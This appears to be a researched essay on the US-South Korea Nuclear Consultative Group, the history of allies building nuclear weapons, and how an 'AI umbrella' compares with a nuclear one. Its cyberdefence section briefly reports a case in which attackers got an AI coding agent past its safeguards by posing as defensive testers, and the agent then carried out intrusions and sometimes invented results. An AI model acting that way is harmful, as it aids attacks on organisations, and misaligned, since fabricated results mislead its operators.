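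The ballistic missile submarine USS Kentucky docked in Busan on 18 July 2023, the day the Nuclear Consultative Group (NCG) first met in Seoul. No such submarine had visited South Korea for more than 40 years. The visit was meant to be seen. It added nothing to American firepower, since the submarine's missiles can reach North Korea from far out in the Pacific, where it is also safer because it is harder to find.

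In Fearon's terms, a visit like this is a small sunk cost and so a weak signal of resolve. Sohn makes the related criticism that Washington tends to send a bomber or submarine whenever allied anxiety rises, which treats the anxiety as a communication problem and leaves the division of authority unchanged. Sohn reports that Seoul now wants advance consultation on the timing and scale of such deployments.

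The promise of regular visits no longer appears in the group's recent statements. American officials repeated it in January 2025, but the December 2025 and June 2026 statements omit it. Ships and aircraft can visit without a public announcement, so the omission shows a change in what Washington publicizes and perhaps nothing more.

### A missing word

The U.S. Department of War's *Joint Press Statement on the Fifth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2025), from December, repeats the U.S. commitment to extended deterrence, including nuclear weapons, but no longer names North Korea. The group's January statement had warned that a nuclear attack by the North would "result in the end of that regime".

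Both governments were softening their language at the time. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) notes that the American National Security Strategy, published a week before the meeting, mentioned neither North Korea nor denuclearisation. Two days earlier, President Lee had adopted the phrase "nuclear-free Korean Peninsula", which South Korean officials said kept the goal of denuclearisation while avoiding a word that Pyongyang hates. The American omission therefore fits a shared wish to restart talks at least as well as American abandonment.

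The sixth meeting, in Seoul on 11 June 2026, restored the reference to the North's threat. USFK's *Joint Press Statement on the Sixth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2026) cites the North's advancing nuclear and missile capabilities and records that the two sides "confirmed their shared goal to denuclearize North Korea." Herald Business' *Seoul and Washington push back against China's tacit acceptance* reports that the group had never named that goal in a joint statement before. The two presidents had done so in their own statements in 2023 and 2024. ABC Color's *Seúl y Washington reincorporan la desnuclearización norcoreana a un informe nuclear clave* (2026) nevertheless treats the June statement as bringing the goal back.

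The warning about the end of the regime did not return. That means little by itself, since the group also left it out in June 2024, under Biden. Both later statements also omit "nuclear and strategic planning", which was a separate heading in the group's work through January 2025. Planning may have moved under conventional-nuclear integration, but if it did not, South Korea has lost the item closest to what it originally asked for.

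North Korea replied three days later that its nuclear status was "irreversibly finalized", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea calls denuclearization an 'irreversibly finalized' matter* (2026). The allies' wording kept shifting. In August, The Japan Times' *North Korea's denuclearization absent from readouts of latest U.S.-South Korea talks* (2026) reported that neither the United States nor South Korea had mentioned denuclearization after their top diplomats met. The American, South Korean and Japanese foreign ministers reaffirmed their commitment to it in Atlanta on 30 October, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korean, US, Japanese FMs reaffirm 'resolute commitment' to complete denuclearization* (2026).

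South Koreans watch this word because they fear that Washington will make a separate deal with North Korea. Hynd and Broad describe a worry in Seoul that Washington might let the North keep its nuclear weapons and shorter-range missiles if it stopped developing missiles that can reach America. After the August omission, Lee's security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, insisted that Seoul must not be sidelined in any such talks (Yi, 2026, *Top security adviser stresses need for 'substantive progress' on NK nuclear issue*).

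If the doubt is whether a president would risk Los Angeles to defend Seoul, such a deal could make the American promise easier to believe, since a president who no longer feared for Los Angeles would risk less by retaliating. It would still hurt trust, because Washington would have removed the danger to itself and left its ally in danger without consulting it.

The group's seventh meeting is due in Washington on 7 and 8 December 2026. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026) reports that the meeting was announced while Kim Jong-un was visiting Beijing, where he and Xi Jinping avoided mentioning denuclearisation in their summit readout.

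### Did it reassure South Koreans?

Gary Samore, who coordinated arms control policy in the Obama White House, told VOA (2023) that the declaration's main purpose was reassurance. Hynd and Broad judge that the allies largely kept their commitments to consult, hold exercises and send strategic forces, but that this had limited effect on how South Koreans see the American guarantee. They blame unclear definitions, thin substance and weak durability. They also think trade disputes wear down trust in the alliance. In 2022, for example, an American law that disadvantaged Korean electric cars caused anger in Seoul.

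The declaration could satisfy only some supporters of a South Korean bomb. Hynd and Broad use Adam Mount and Toby Dalton's classification of these supporters as "zealots", "populists" and "alliance bargainers". Alliance bargainers want concessions from Washington, and the Nuclear Consultative Group (NCG) was one. Populists follow public opinion, while zealots believe that only a nuclear weapon can deter a nuclear weapon, so a consultative group won't change their minds.

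The threat from North Korea has also grown. Analysts cited by AsiaOne estimate that a new plant at Yongbyon could produce about 160 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, adding to an earlier capacity of about 215 kilograms. At 25 kilograms a bomb, a standard rule of thumb, the total would be enough for 15 bombs a year instead of about nine. South Koreans could therefore feel less safe than in 2023 even if the declaration has worked as intended.

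Public opinion is only a rough check on what the Declaration changed. In a 2022 Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey, 71 percent of South Koreans supported an independent nuclear programme and 56 percent favoured bringing back American tactical nuclear weapons, so at least 27 percent backed both. Many probably wanted stronger protection in general and had not chosen independence over the alliance. In August 2026, Gallup Korea found 65 percent in favour of a South Korean bomb.

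The six-point difference is not good evidence that the declaration changed opinion. If each pollster had interviewed 1,000 people at random, chance alone would rarely produce a gap larger than about four points. But pollsters differ in how they word questions and find respondents, and mentioning sanctions in a question could considerably reduce support for a bomb. Hynd and Broad cite work by Sangyong Son and Jong Hee Park on this "enlightening effect."

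Even identical polls from 2022 and 2026 could not isolate the cause of a change in South Korean opinion. In between, South Korea went through the declaration, Trump's return to office, an attempt at martial law and a change of government, while North Korea kept building weapons. Measuring the declaration's effect would require asking similar people the same question just before and just after 26 April 2023, and even then other news from Yoon's trip could have affected their answers.

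Survey experiments avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different information and comparing their answers. Lauren Sukin's *Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire* (2020) reports one from South Korea, in which a more credible American nuclear commitment raised support for a South Korean bomb. Sukin attributes this to some people's fear that the United States will be too willing to use nuclear weapons, which leads them to prefer that South Korea make the decision.

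To see how this could happen, suppose again that the yearly chance of a crisis is 0.1 and that abandonment would bring a loss of 100. If a firmer promise raises South Korean trust from 0.7 to 0.8, the expected loss from relying on Washington falls from 3 to 2. But if the promise also makes people fear an American nuclear strike on the peninsula, and that fear adds an expected loss of 1.5, the total is 3.5, so reliance is less attractive than before even though the promise is easier to believe.

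Sukin's experiment randomly assigned participants, so it gives stronger evidence about cause than any poll, but it measures how people respond to a short text. People judge real commitments after years of news, argument and partisan loyalty, and the public does not decide whether to build a bomb. The CSIS survey of South Korean experts also points the other way, since many respondents said they would support nuclear weapons more if the United States withdrew from its allies. The findings are compatible if some South Koreans mainly fear abandonment and others mainly fear entrapment. In that case, the submarine in Busan may have reassured the first group and alarmed the second, while a reliable promise to consult before any nuclear use would address some of both groups' fears.

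## When have doubts about a protector led allies to build their own bomb?

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and more than a dozen others ran programmes with a military side and gave them up, according to *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016). *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) counts about thirty states that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States.

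### What the cross-national studies find

Bleek and Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, compared many countries statistically and did a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that security guarantees make the states that receive them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

In *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, Reiter (2014) found strong statistical evidence that foreign nuclear weapons on a state's soil weaken its motives for getting its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that foreign troops do. Fuhrmann and Sechser found that foreign-deployed nuclear weapons made no detectable difference to whether enemies attacked. The two results are compatible, because nuclear weapons stationed in Belgium, for example, may reassure the Belgian government without doing much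 more to deter Russia.

Other statistical work is as divided about alliances. One study that Lanoszka reviews found that an alliance with a major power makes a state less likely even to consider nuclear weapons. Another found that a nuclear protector discourages states from going further with a programme but has little effect on whether they have one. A test of how well such findings hold up found only a weak link between alliances and proliferation.

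The answer depends partly on which states count as having tried. Many researchers sort states by whether they did nothing, explored the option, pursued a weapon or acquired one. Lanoszka complains that the usual data include Indonesia because of its leaders' boasts but miss West Germany. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, reports that the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy counted 12 of 27 American clients, or 44 percent, as exploring or pursuing nuclear weapons during the Cold War, including West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Narang, by contrast, treats South Korea and Taiwan as countries that never pursued the bomb. Removing all three countries from Gerzhoy's 12 leaves 9 of 27, or 33 percent.

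A harder problem is that protectors do not give guarantees at random. Suppose that 20 states face a dangerous enemy and 80 do not. A guarantee cuts a threatened state's chance of starting a nuclear weapons programme from 50 to 25 percent, and safe states have a 5 percent chance. If the protector guarantees only the 20 threatened states, five of them start a programme, against four of the other 80. Protected states are then five times as likely as unprotected ones to start a programme, even though the guarantee halved their chance of doing so.

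Researchers try to correct for this by accounting for the danger each state faces, but they estimate that danger from outside. The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Reiter points out that a threatened state may refuse foreign nuclear weapons for fear of entrapment, so the states that host them are partly those that already trusted the protector.

By Lanoszka's classification, only two of the ten states that built nuclear weapons, Britain and France, had formal American defence treaties. Two cases are too few for any statistical method to show much about when treaty allies build their own bomb, so we have to rely more on the case histories.

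### Britain decided before it had a guarantee

British scientists worked on the American bomb during the Second World War, although the United States kept major secrets from them. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 to continue the partnership after the war, but most members of Congress did not know this. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, which restricted foreign access to American nuclear information and made no exception for Britain.

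Clement Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. The decision came more than two years before the United States promised to defend Britain in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. Ministers could reasonably fear that the Americans would withdraw from Europe, as they had after 1918, but they cannot have lost faith in an American nuclear umbrella, because none existed yet.

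Betts thinks Britain and France built nuclear forces mainly because they still saw themselves as great powers entitled to the highest military rank, whatever Washington did. A famous story about Britain supports this. An official who attended a ministerial meeting in October 1946 recalled decades later that Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin wanted a bomb with a Union Jack on top, because he did not want any successor to be spoken to as the American Secretary of State had just spoken to him. Such a late recollection may be unreliable, but it fits the dates better than Narang's view that doubts about the American commitment led Britain to build.

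By building its own bomb, Britain regained the American cooperation it had lost. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and Britain tested hydrogen bombs. The following summer Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with allies that had made substantial progress on their own, a condition that only Britain met. The United States and Britain signed a Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958. Britain has relied on American technology ever since, and Lanoszka notes that only France can maintain its arsenal without it.

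### France built one under the umbrella

France is the clearest case of an ally that built a bomb despite having a treaty with the United States and American troops on its soil. Pierre Mendès France's government authorised secret preparatory work in December 1954, a few months after France lost its war in Indochina. In April 1958, before Charles de Gaulle returned to power, Prime Minister Félix Gaillard set a date for a test, which took place in the Algerian desert in February 1960.

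In 1956, Britain and France attacked Egypt in the Suez crisis. The United States used financial pressure to make them stop, while the Soviet Union hinted at rocket attacks on both. The United States would not have fought for the Suez Canal or Algeria. Debs and Monteiro argue that a protected state may still want the bomb if it has secondary security goals that its protector does not share, and France had several.

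Allies also had good reason to doubt that American troops would stay in Europe. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) describes how successive American administrations in the first decade of the Cold War tried to build up France and West Germany so that those troops could leave. These efforts failed, but a French planner in 1955 could not have known that they would.

Distrust is hard to separate from concern for status here, because a humiliation such as Suez increases both. Comparing France with Italy and West Germany helps a little. All three had the same American promise, and in the late 1950s they briefly planned to develop nuclear weapons together, but only France continued. This fits Betts's explanation, since France claimed a great-power rank that the two defeated states could not. But the defeated states also faced far more suspicion from their neighbours, and West Germany had promised not to make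 nuclear weapons. So distrust probably mattered more to France than to Britain, without being enough on its own.

The United States withheld help with the bomb but never made France choose between the bomb and the alliance. Kennedy told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that helping the French would make the Germans more likely to want a bomb too. De Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command in 1966 but kept it in the alliance. A threat to abandon France would have been hard to carry out, because the American troops defending West Germany stood between France and the Soviet army.

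### How close did West Germany come?

Chancellor Konrad Adenauer pledged in 1954 that West Germany would not produce nuclear weapons, as part of the settlement that brought it into NATO. Lanoszka dates West Germany's renewed interest in them to the mid-1950s, when President Eisenhower was relying more on nuclear weapons and less on ground troops. American newspapers then reported plans for large troop withdrawals from Europe. West Germany joined the project with France and Italy soon afterwards.

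Eisenhower did not mind the prospect of a German bomb, on the principle of "one main enemy at a time", but it worried Kennedy a great deal. The National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* quotes a British record from September 1962 in which Kennedy said that if Germany began a programme, the United States might have to "haul out" of Europe. In February 1963 he wrote to two senior officials, in *President Kennedy to Honorable William Tyler*, that he doubted Bonn would keep Adenauer's pledge. The Multilateral Force, the jointly owned nuclear fleet, was supposed to give the Germans a reason to keep it.

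Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that guarantees alone would not have stopped West Germany from building its own bomb between 1954 and 1969, and that Washington also had to threaten to abandon it. Kennedy's remark shows that he considered this threat, but because he made the remark to the British defence minister, it is weaker evidence that the Germans heard and feared the threat.

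American officials also found no West German weapons programme. The embassy in Bonn reported in July 1962 that the government had no deliberate intention of starting one, though some leaders kept the possibility in mind for the future. An intelligence estimate in June 1963 found no sign of plans for an independent weapon, but warned that a large civilian nuclear industry could bring West Germany close to being able to build one. A government that wants to keep the option open is easier to dissuade than one that has started building, so West Germany is a less impressive example of successful coercion than Taiwan or South Korea would be.

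Lanoszka gives domestic politics more credit for West Germany's final step, signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger never approved the treaty, and conservatives feared that signing it would leave the country "defenseless" against Moscow, according to the National Security Archive. Willy Brandt's government signed in November 1969, soon after taking office. Both chancellors faced American pressure, so pressure alone cannot explain why only one signed. But earlier pressure may explain why politicians in Bonn were by then arguing about whether to sign the treaty and no longer about whether to seek a weapon.

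Germans are again debating nuclear weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) reports that some members of the Alternative for Germany party have called for a German bomb. Klaus Naumann, a former head of the armed forces, has called in a joint statement for Germany to take part in a European deterrent. Only the first proposal would break with Bonn's 1969 decision to forgo its own nuclear weapons.

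### Taiwan stopped twice

Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test. At the time, it had a defence treaty with the United States and hosted American troops and nuclear weapons. It bought a Canadian research reactor similar to the one that made plutonium for India's 1974 test, and worked on ways to extract plutonium from the fuel.

Lanoszka attributes Taiwan's interest in the bomb to fear of abandonment as Washington moved closer to Beijing. China's own bomb seems to have mattered first, since Nixon did not visit Beijing until 1972, but the American opening to China gave Taiwan a reason to persist. It also gave Washington a reason to stop Taiwan's programme, because a Taiwanese bomb would have wrecked its new relationship with Beijing.

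In 1976 and 1977 American officials pressed Taiwan to give up its plutonium work. Taiwan appeared to comply, but Lanoszka's table of nuclear programmes shows weapons activity again in 1987 and 1988. By then the United States had recognised Beijing, and its defence treaty with Taiwan had lapsed at the start of 1980. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the institute's reactor.

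The idea that promises restrain allies does not easily explain the second halt, because the formal promise had ended by then. A threat to leave cannot have meant much either, since the United States had largely left. But Taiwan still depended on it for arms, reactor fuel and export sales, which supports Lanoszka's argument that economic and technological leverage works better than threats to the alliance.

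### Was the promise enough?

Reassurance is the simplest explanation for restraint, since a protected ally gains little from building a bomb. Gerzhoy finds that 15 of 27 American clients never explored nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Reassurance can explain many of these cases, but some allies had other reasons. Norway had little interest in hosting American forces or making its own bomb, and Lanoszka attributes its restraint mostly to domestic politics.

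Lanoszka argues that allies judge the strength of a nuclear promise by the conventional forces stationed with them, and that a large, unilateral withdrawal can make them doubt the promise enough to consider a nuclear weapons programme worthwhile. West Germany fits this pattern, as does South Korea, where Park Chung-hee began a secret programme after the 1971 troop withdrawal.

This conflicts with Reiter's finding that troops make no difference. (Lanoszka cites Reiter as evidence that they do, but Reiter's own account of the results does not support this.) The two might measure different things. A statistical comparison mostly measures the difference between allies that host troops and allies that do not, while Lanoszka studies the shock of losing them. Three or four withdrawals would barely affect the results from a large data set, and they are too few to settle the matter by themselves.

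### Can a threat to leave stop an ally that fears being left?

Gerzhoy assumes that an ally facing a dangerous enemy will always want its own bomb, because no promise made today binds a future president. The protector therefore has to threaten to withdraw protection if the ally builds one, and assure the ally that protection will continue if it stops. The threat works best on allies that depend heavily on the protector's forces.

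Lanoszka finds this paradoxical. If fear of abandonment creates the desire for a bomb, threatening abandonment ought to make it worse. The earlier inequality shows when each of them is right. An ally relies on its protector while q(1 − r)H, the expected loss from abandonment, is smaller than C, the cost of independence. A threat adds some amount T to C. But if it also lowers the ally's trust r by an amount d, it adds q × d × H to the expected loss. The threat helps only if:

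**T > q × d × H**

With q at 0.1 and H at 100, a threat that adds a penalty of 2 for building the bomb works as long as it reduces trust by less than 20 percentage points. If trust falls further, the threat makes building more attractive. The assurance Gerzhoy describes keeps this fall in trust, d, small.

An ally has little reason to give in to a threat to end its protection if it expects to lose that protection anyway. President Carter's policy towards South Korea came close to creating this problem. Carter wanted officials to tell President Park Chung Hee that producing nuclear weapons would end the security relationship, but he was planning to withdraw all American ground troops regardless.

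How often Washington made such threats is also uncertain. Lanoszka found no document that clearly links South Korea's programme to an end of the alliance, and notes that the source cited for Rumsfeld's warning is a 1995 interview. In a note written nearer the time, the British ambassador in Seoul reported that his American colleague had orders to threaten Park with the loss of economic aid and of the nuclear weapons stationed in Korea, which was serious but less than ending the alliance.

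Miller largely accepts Gerzhoy's account but asks why allies did not foresee the pressure and stay away from nuclear weapons. Miller argues that the United States had no reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until it acted against South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. Lanoszka replies that Washington handled both cases quietly, partly to avoid alarming China and Japan, so other allies had little chance to learn from them.

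All of this assumes that the protector still objects to its allies building a bomb. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation*, based on 42 interviews with American experts, found that most still oppose allied nuclear weapons but that curiosity about the idea is growing. If a president came to share that curiosity, T would shrink towards zero.

### Half a guarantee

Debs and Monteiro also consider the enemy, which the other two explanations mostly leave out. They argue that a state needs both willingness and opportunity to build a bomb. It is willing if a bomb would improve its security by more than the programme costs, and it has the opportunity if its enemies will not attack before the bomb is ready. A protector's promise reduces willingness by making a bomb less necessary, while its presence increases opportunity by making it more dangerous for enemies to attack the ally's nuclear sites.

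A partial guarantee can therefore be worse for non-proliferation than either a strong one or none. As an invented example, let g be the strength of the guarantee, from 0 to 1. Suppose a bomb's benefit to the ally is 10 × (1 − g) and its drawbacks total 4, so the ally wants one if g is below 0.6. Suppose also that the enemy would lose 3 + 10g by attacking the programme and 6 by letting the ally finish, so it holds back if g is above 0.3. The ally both wants the bomb and can get it only when g is between 0.3 and 0.6. Weakening the guarantee from 0.8 to 0.5 would therefore lead the ally to build a bomb, while weakening it to 0.1 would leave the ally too exposed to attack to try.

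In the same example, threats to leave work only on some allies. If g is 0.5 for a weak ally and its protector credibly threatens to cut it to zero, the enemy could attack, so the ally gives up its bomb. But if an ally's army is strong enough that attacking it would cost the enemy 7 even without a protector, the ally can finish its bomb at any level of g. Debs and Monteiro conclude that threats restrain weak allies, while a protector has to offer strong ones more protection or accept their bomb. They cite Taiwan as a case where threats worked and Israel as one where they did not.

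The history of the ten nuclear states fits this theory. Debs and Monteiro find that no state acquired the bomb without perceiving a serious threat, whatever prestige it hoped to gain, and that no weak state did so without a powerful ally. On this view, status may have made Britain and France more eager to build the bomb, but it would not have been enough without the Soviet threat.

West Germany is also a hard case for Monteiro and Debs. Miller objects that *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) cannot explain why Bonn wanted nuclear weapons, since the United States shared its only serious enemy and had hundreds of thousands of troops in the country. Their later book partly answers this by counting doubts about a protector's *future* reliability. This makes the theory fit West Germany but also weakens it, because almost any ally that wanted a bomb can be said to have had such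 doubts.

The opportunity half is also hard to observe among American allies. No enemy bombed the nuclear sites of South Korea or Taiwan. Fear of a North Korean or Chinese attack may have influenced their leaders, but historians have clearer evidence of American pressure, which appears throughout the records of both cases.

The three explanations work best at different stages. Reassurance explains why some allies never started a weapons programme, and American leverage explains why weak allies that started one then stopped. Programmes went ahead when the ally was strong enough, or well enough placed, that Washington could not credibly threaten to punish it.

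### When doubt became a programme

Doubt turned into a serious attempt at nuclear weapons under these conditions:

- The protector withdrew troops, or seemed about to, without the ally's agreement. South Korea in 1971 is the best example and West Germany in the mid-1950s a weaker one, because Bonn's plans never got far. The condition rests on these two cases, and Reiter's statistics do not support it.
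- The ally's main enemy acquired nuclear weapons and the protector then sought better relations with that enemy. This rests on Taiwan alone, and the programme began before the diplomacy did.
- The ally had interests that the protector would not fight for. Among treaty allies this rests on France, where wounded status is a competing explanation.
- The protector shut the ally out of technology they had developed together. This rests on Britain, which had no American defence treaty when it decided.
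- The protector promised protection but stationed few forces to back it. Lanoszka finds that this alarmed Australia into seeking a bomb, which it dropped when the Labor Party came to power. It is one case, and an election ended it.

Whether an ally that started a weapons programme went on to build a bomb depended on how much its protector could take away. Britain and France built bombs, while South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American money, technology and arms, did not. These four cases support this explanation, more than support any single trigger for starting a programme. But even South Korea and Taiwan resumed forbidden nuclear work after the United States thought it had stopped them.

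## Where does the comparison between a nuclear umbrella and an AI umbrella hold, and where does it fail?

Allies that considered building nuclear weapons were mostly judging one promise, that the United States would risk its own cities to defend theirs. An AI umbrella would combine promises of access, defence and restraint, and an ally would have different reasons to doubt each. The comparison holds at a basic level, because the ally still has to rely on what another government will choose to do later. It fails mainly because that government might have different reasons for breaking a promise about AI than a nuclear one.

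### What researchers have made of the analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history or strategy. The works fall into four groups, which cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Much of the security work concerns rivals, especially the United States and China, and none of the four groups is about allies.

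Hatz also lists objections to the analogy. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy. Software is harder to detect than a uranium plant, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the dangers, and nobody can predict how fast the technology will improve. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful, because it supplies precise concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

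The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. One study in the review concludes that rivals will not regard an AI plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Allies could object to an AI umbrella for the same reason.

Hatz searched only for works that draw on the nuclear case, so the review can't show whether another comparison would be more useful. For access to AI, satellite navigation is probably a closer match.

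### Access: a promise that allies test every day

For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the signal in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that this possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Most European governments never built their own nuclear weapons. The earlier inequality suggests why. A satellite network costs much less than an arsenal and provokes much less American anger, so a small doubt can justify it. European governments also wanted the industry that Galileo would support, so distrust was not their only motive.

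An ally can spend seventy years under the nuclear umbrella without learning whether its protector would keep its promise, because nuclear protection works as long as nobody fires the weapons. Allies use AI daily, as they use GPS, so an ally that relies on American AI learns every day whether the United States is still providing it. A protector can therefore earn trust through years of reliable service. It can also cut off a ministry within an hour and restore access the next day, which makes access convenient leverage in a trade dispute.

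In ordinary times, a country that promises its allies access to its AI gives up little by keeping the promise. A president who orders nuclear retaliation for an attack on Seoul might lose Los Angeles, but letting a Korean hospital use an American model carries no such risk and earns an American company money. The nuclear promise also served American interests. ChinaTalk's *Will everyone get nukes* argues that it helped keep allied economies open to American trade.

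The danger in sharing AI comes from what might happen once an ally has access to it. Thieves could steal the weights from an allied data centre, a rival could train its own model on answers obtained through an allied account, or criminals could use the model for hacking. The ally's government might also use it in ways the protector dislikes. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, asks how advanced AI targeting would affect a crisis in Korea, where the South already plans to strike the North's weapons with conventional missiles. If better targeting tempted Seoul to strike first, Washington could be drawn into a war it did not choose. American bombs stationed with NATO allies have coded locks that stop the allies from using them alone, but a targeting model running in a Korean data centre might have no such lock.

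These dangers grow with the strength of the model, so a protector is most tempted to withhold the models its ally most wants. According to reports cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, Washington's cut-off in June 2026 came after someone found a way around safeguards. An ally can reduce the danger by guarding its data centres and vetting its users, whereas South Korea can do nothing comparable about the North Korean missiles that threaten Los Angeles.

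Scarce computing power gives the protector another reason to break its commitment. The same American submarines can protect both Japan and Germany, but a chip processing a request from a ministry in Tokyo cannot serve a hospital in Ohio at the same moment. In a shortage, American customers would probably come first.

Losing AI access would harm an ally less than losing a war, but the ally needs that access far more often than it needs military help. In the earlier example, South Korea needed nuclear protection in only one year in ten, so with trust of 0.8 its expected yearly loss from relying on that protection was 2. Because an ally needs AI access every year, a harm of 10 instead of 100 gives the same expected loss at the same level of trust. A government may still give priority to the nuclear promise if it fears a rare disaster more than a smaller but more frequent harm with the same expected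 loss.

### Defence: who would help during a cyberattack?

Suppose again that North Korean hackers use AI to break into South Korea's electricity grid. Such attacks are already practical. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The group tricked the model by presenting the work as defensive testing, and the model carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It broke into only a few targets and sometimes invented results. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that one full AI attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65, although no public model could finish the attack at the time.

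Most of the help Washington could offer, such as early access to strong models and assistance with repairs, would not require it to threaten North Korea or expose American cities to attack. Seoul therefore has less reason to doubt this help than a nuclear guarantee, and it can check in peacetime whether the help is arriving. Help that arrives before an attack matters most. Security companies report that AI has cut their investigations from hours to minutes, and a response that waited for the two presidents to confer would come too late.

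Technical skill helped end a global crisis in 2017, when a young researcher found a kill switch for a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm had infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England. Chatham House concludes that countries need technical authority, trusted information and private channels to companies and other governments. It also warns that siding with a superpower doesn't guarantee access to the best AI models in a crisis.

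The United States and South Korea run much of the same software. When American engineers fix a flaw in it, South Koreans benefit too, so the United States would help defend South Korea even if it didn't care about South Korea's security. But a serious flaw could lead to attacks on both countries at once, and the United States would probably protect its own hospitals first.

The protector might still threaten retaliation for the gravest attacks, but this threat is weaker under an AI umbrella than a nuclear one because the attacker may be harder to identify. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, observe that launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics leave a nuclear attacker little hope of hiding. But AI could help create attacks that are much harder to trace, or spread false evidence about who was responsible.

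Suppose the protector has a 25 percent chance of identifying the attacker, and would retaliate 40 percent of the time if it did. The attacker then faces a 10 percent chance of retaliation. In the earlier examples, a 5 percent chance was enough to deter an enemy expecting nuclear ruin, while deterring one expecting a limited response took a 20 percent chance. A 10 percent chance would therefore deter a nuclear strike, but not an attack on the grid that would bring only a limited response.

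Tracing an AI-enabled attack is sometimes possible. Anthropic attributed the 2025 campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. But those attackers used Anthropic's own service, and the company would have seen much less if they had run a downloadable model on their own machines.

An ally can do more for itself against hackers than against missiles. Woodward and Rogoyski find that AI-enabled attacks so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which a Korean utility can fix without a frontier model. Losing access to frontier models would still hurt the ally. In July 2026 British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, against a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. It succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest private models, tested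 with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times.

Moonshot has since released a stronger model, so that gap may have narrowed. But if South Korea lost access to American AI, its defenders would have to rely on downloadable models, while its attackers could use those and also misuse private models through ordinary accounts.

### Restraint: when the protector is the danger

Allies have rarely feared that the United States would use its nuclear weapons against them, because the weapons are far too destructive for settling a dispute over tariffs. A lead in AI is easier to abuse because the protector can use it to put limited pressure on allies. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the argument of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman that a state at the hub of a global network can cut others off or monitor what passes through it. Washington could do either with AI today without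 a large lead.

A more extreme fear is that the protector will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower every other country, allies included. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* explains that this could happen once AI does most of the work of improving AI, because the country with the best models would then also improve them fastest and its lead would keep growing.

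Whether the lead keeps growing depends on whether the follower's research speeds up too. Suppose a leader is three months ahead when its AI doubles the speed of its research. If the follower never speeds up, after a year it is 15 months behind at its own pace. If it speeds up on reaching the same level three months later, the lead stops growing at what used to be six months of progress, which the follower can now cover in three. Even a three-month gap might be too much, since Generous and colleagues think a gap of several months could bring a massive strategic advantage. Most allies have little computing power, so they are more like the follower that never speeds up.

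*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a "Vassal's Wager", in which a smaller state sides with a superpower and hopes that it wins. Even if the superpower wins, the smaller state would have no recourse against anything its patron did, including violating its sovereignty. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht suggests that the dominant power might want an ally's land, a military base or a resource. This is plausible, given that President Trump has already linked the future of American troops in Europe to allies' positions on Greenland.

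The protector could promise restraint before gaining a decisive AI advantage, but the promise would be hard to enforce. In Fearon's model, a public pledge ties a leader's hands because somebody will punish the leader for backing down from it. Foreign governments could not punish a state with a decisive advantage, leaving only its own voters and institutions to do so. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine anything Washington could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards, except perhaps building the restraint into the models.

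*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes that the United States and China agree to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits before either knows who will win the AI race. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power to a 20 percent chance of all of it. South Korea has almost no chance of winning, so it can't offer the same trade, but it can offer help now. Forethought, a research organisation, published a post advising middle powers to use the United States' need for their help in beating China as leverage. That leverage would shrink once the race was over.

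*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a harsher settlement, in which the winner forcibly stops all other AI programmes but guarantees not to interfere in other countries' affairs and shares the peaceful benefits. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But that treaty recognised five nuclear powers, including two hostile superpowers that could restrain each other, while this settlement would leave only one AI power.

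### How likely is so large a lead?

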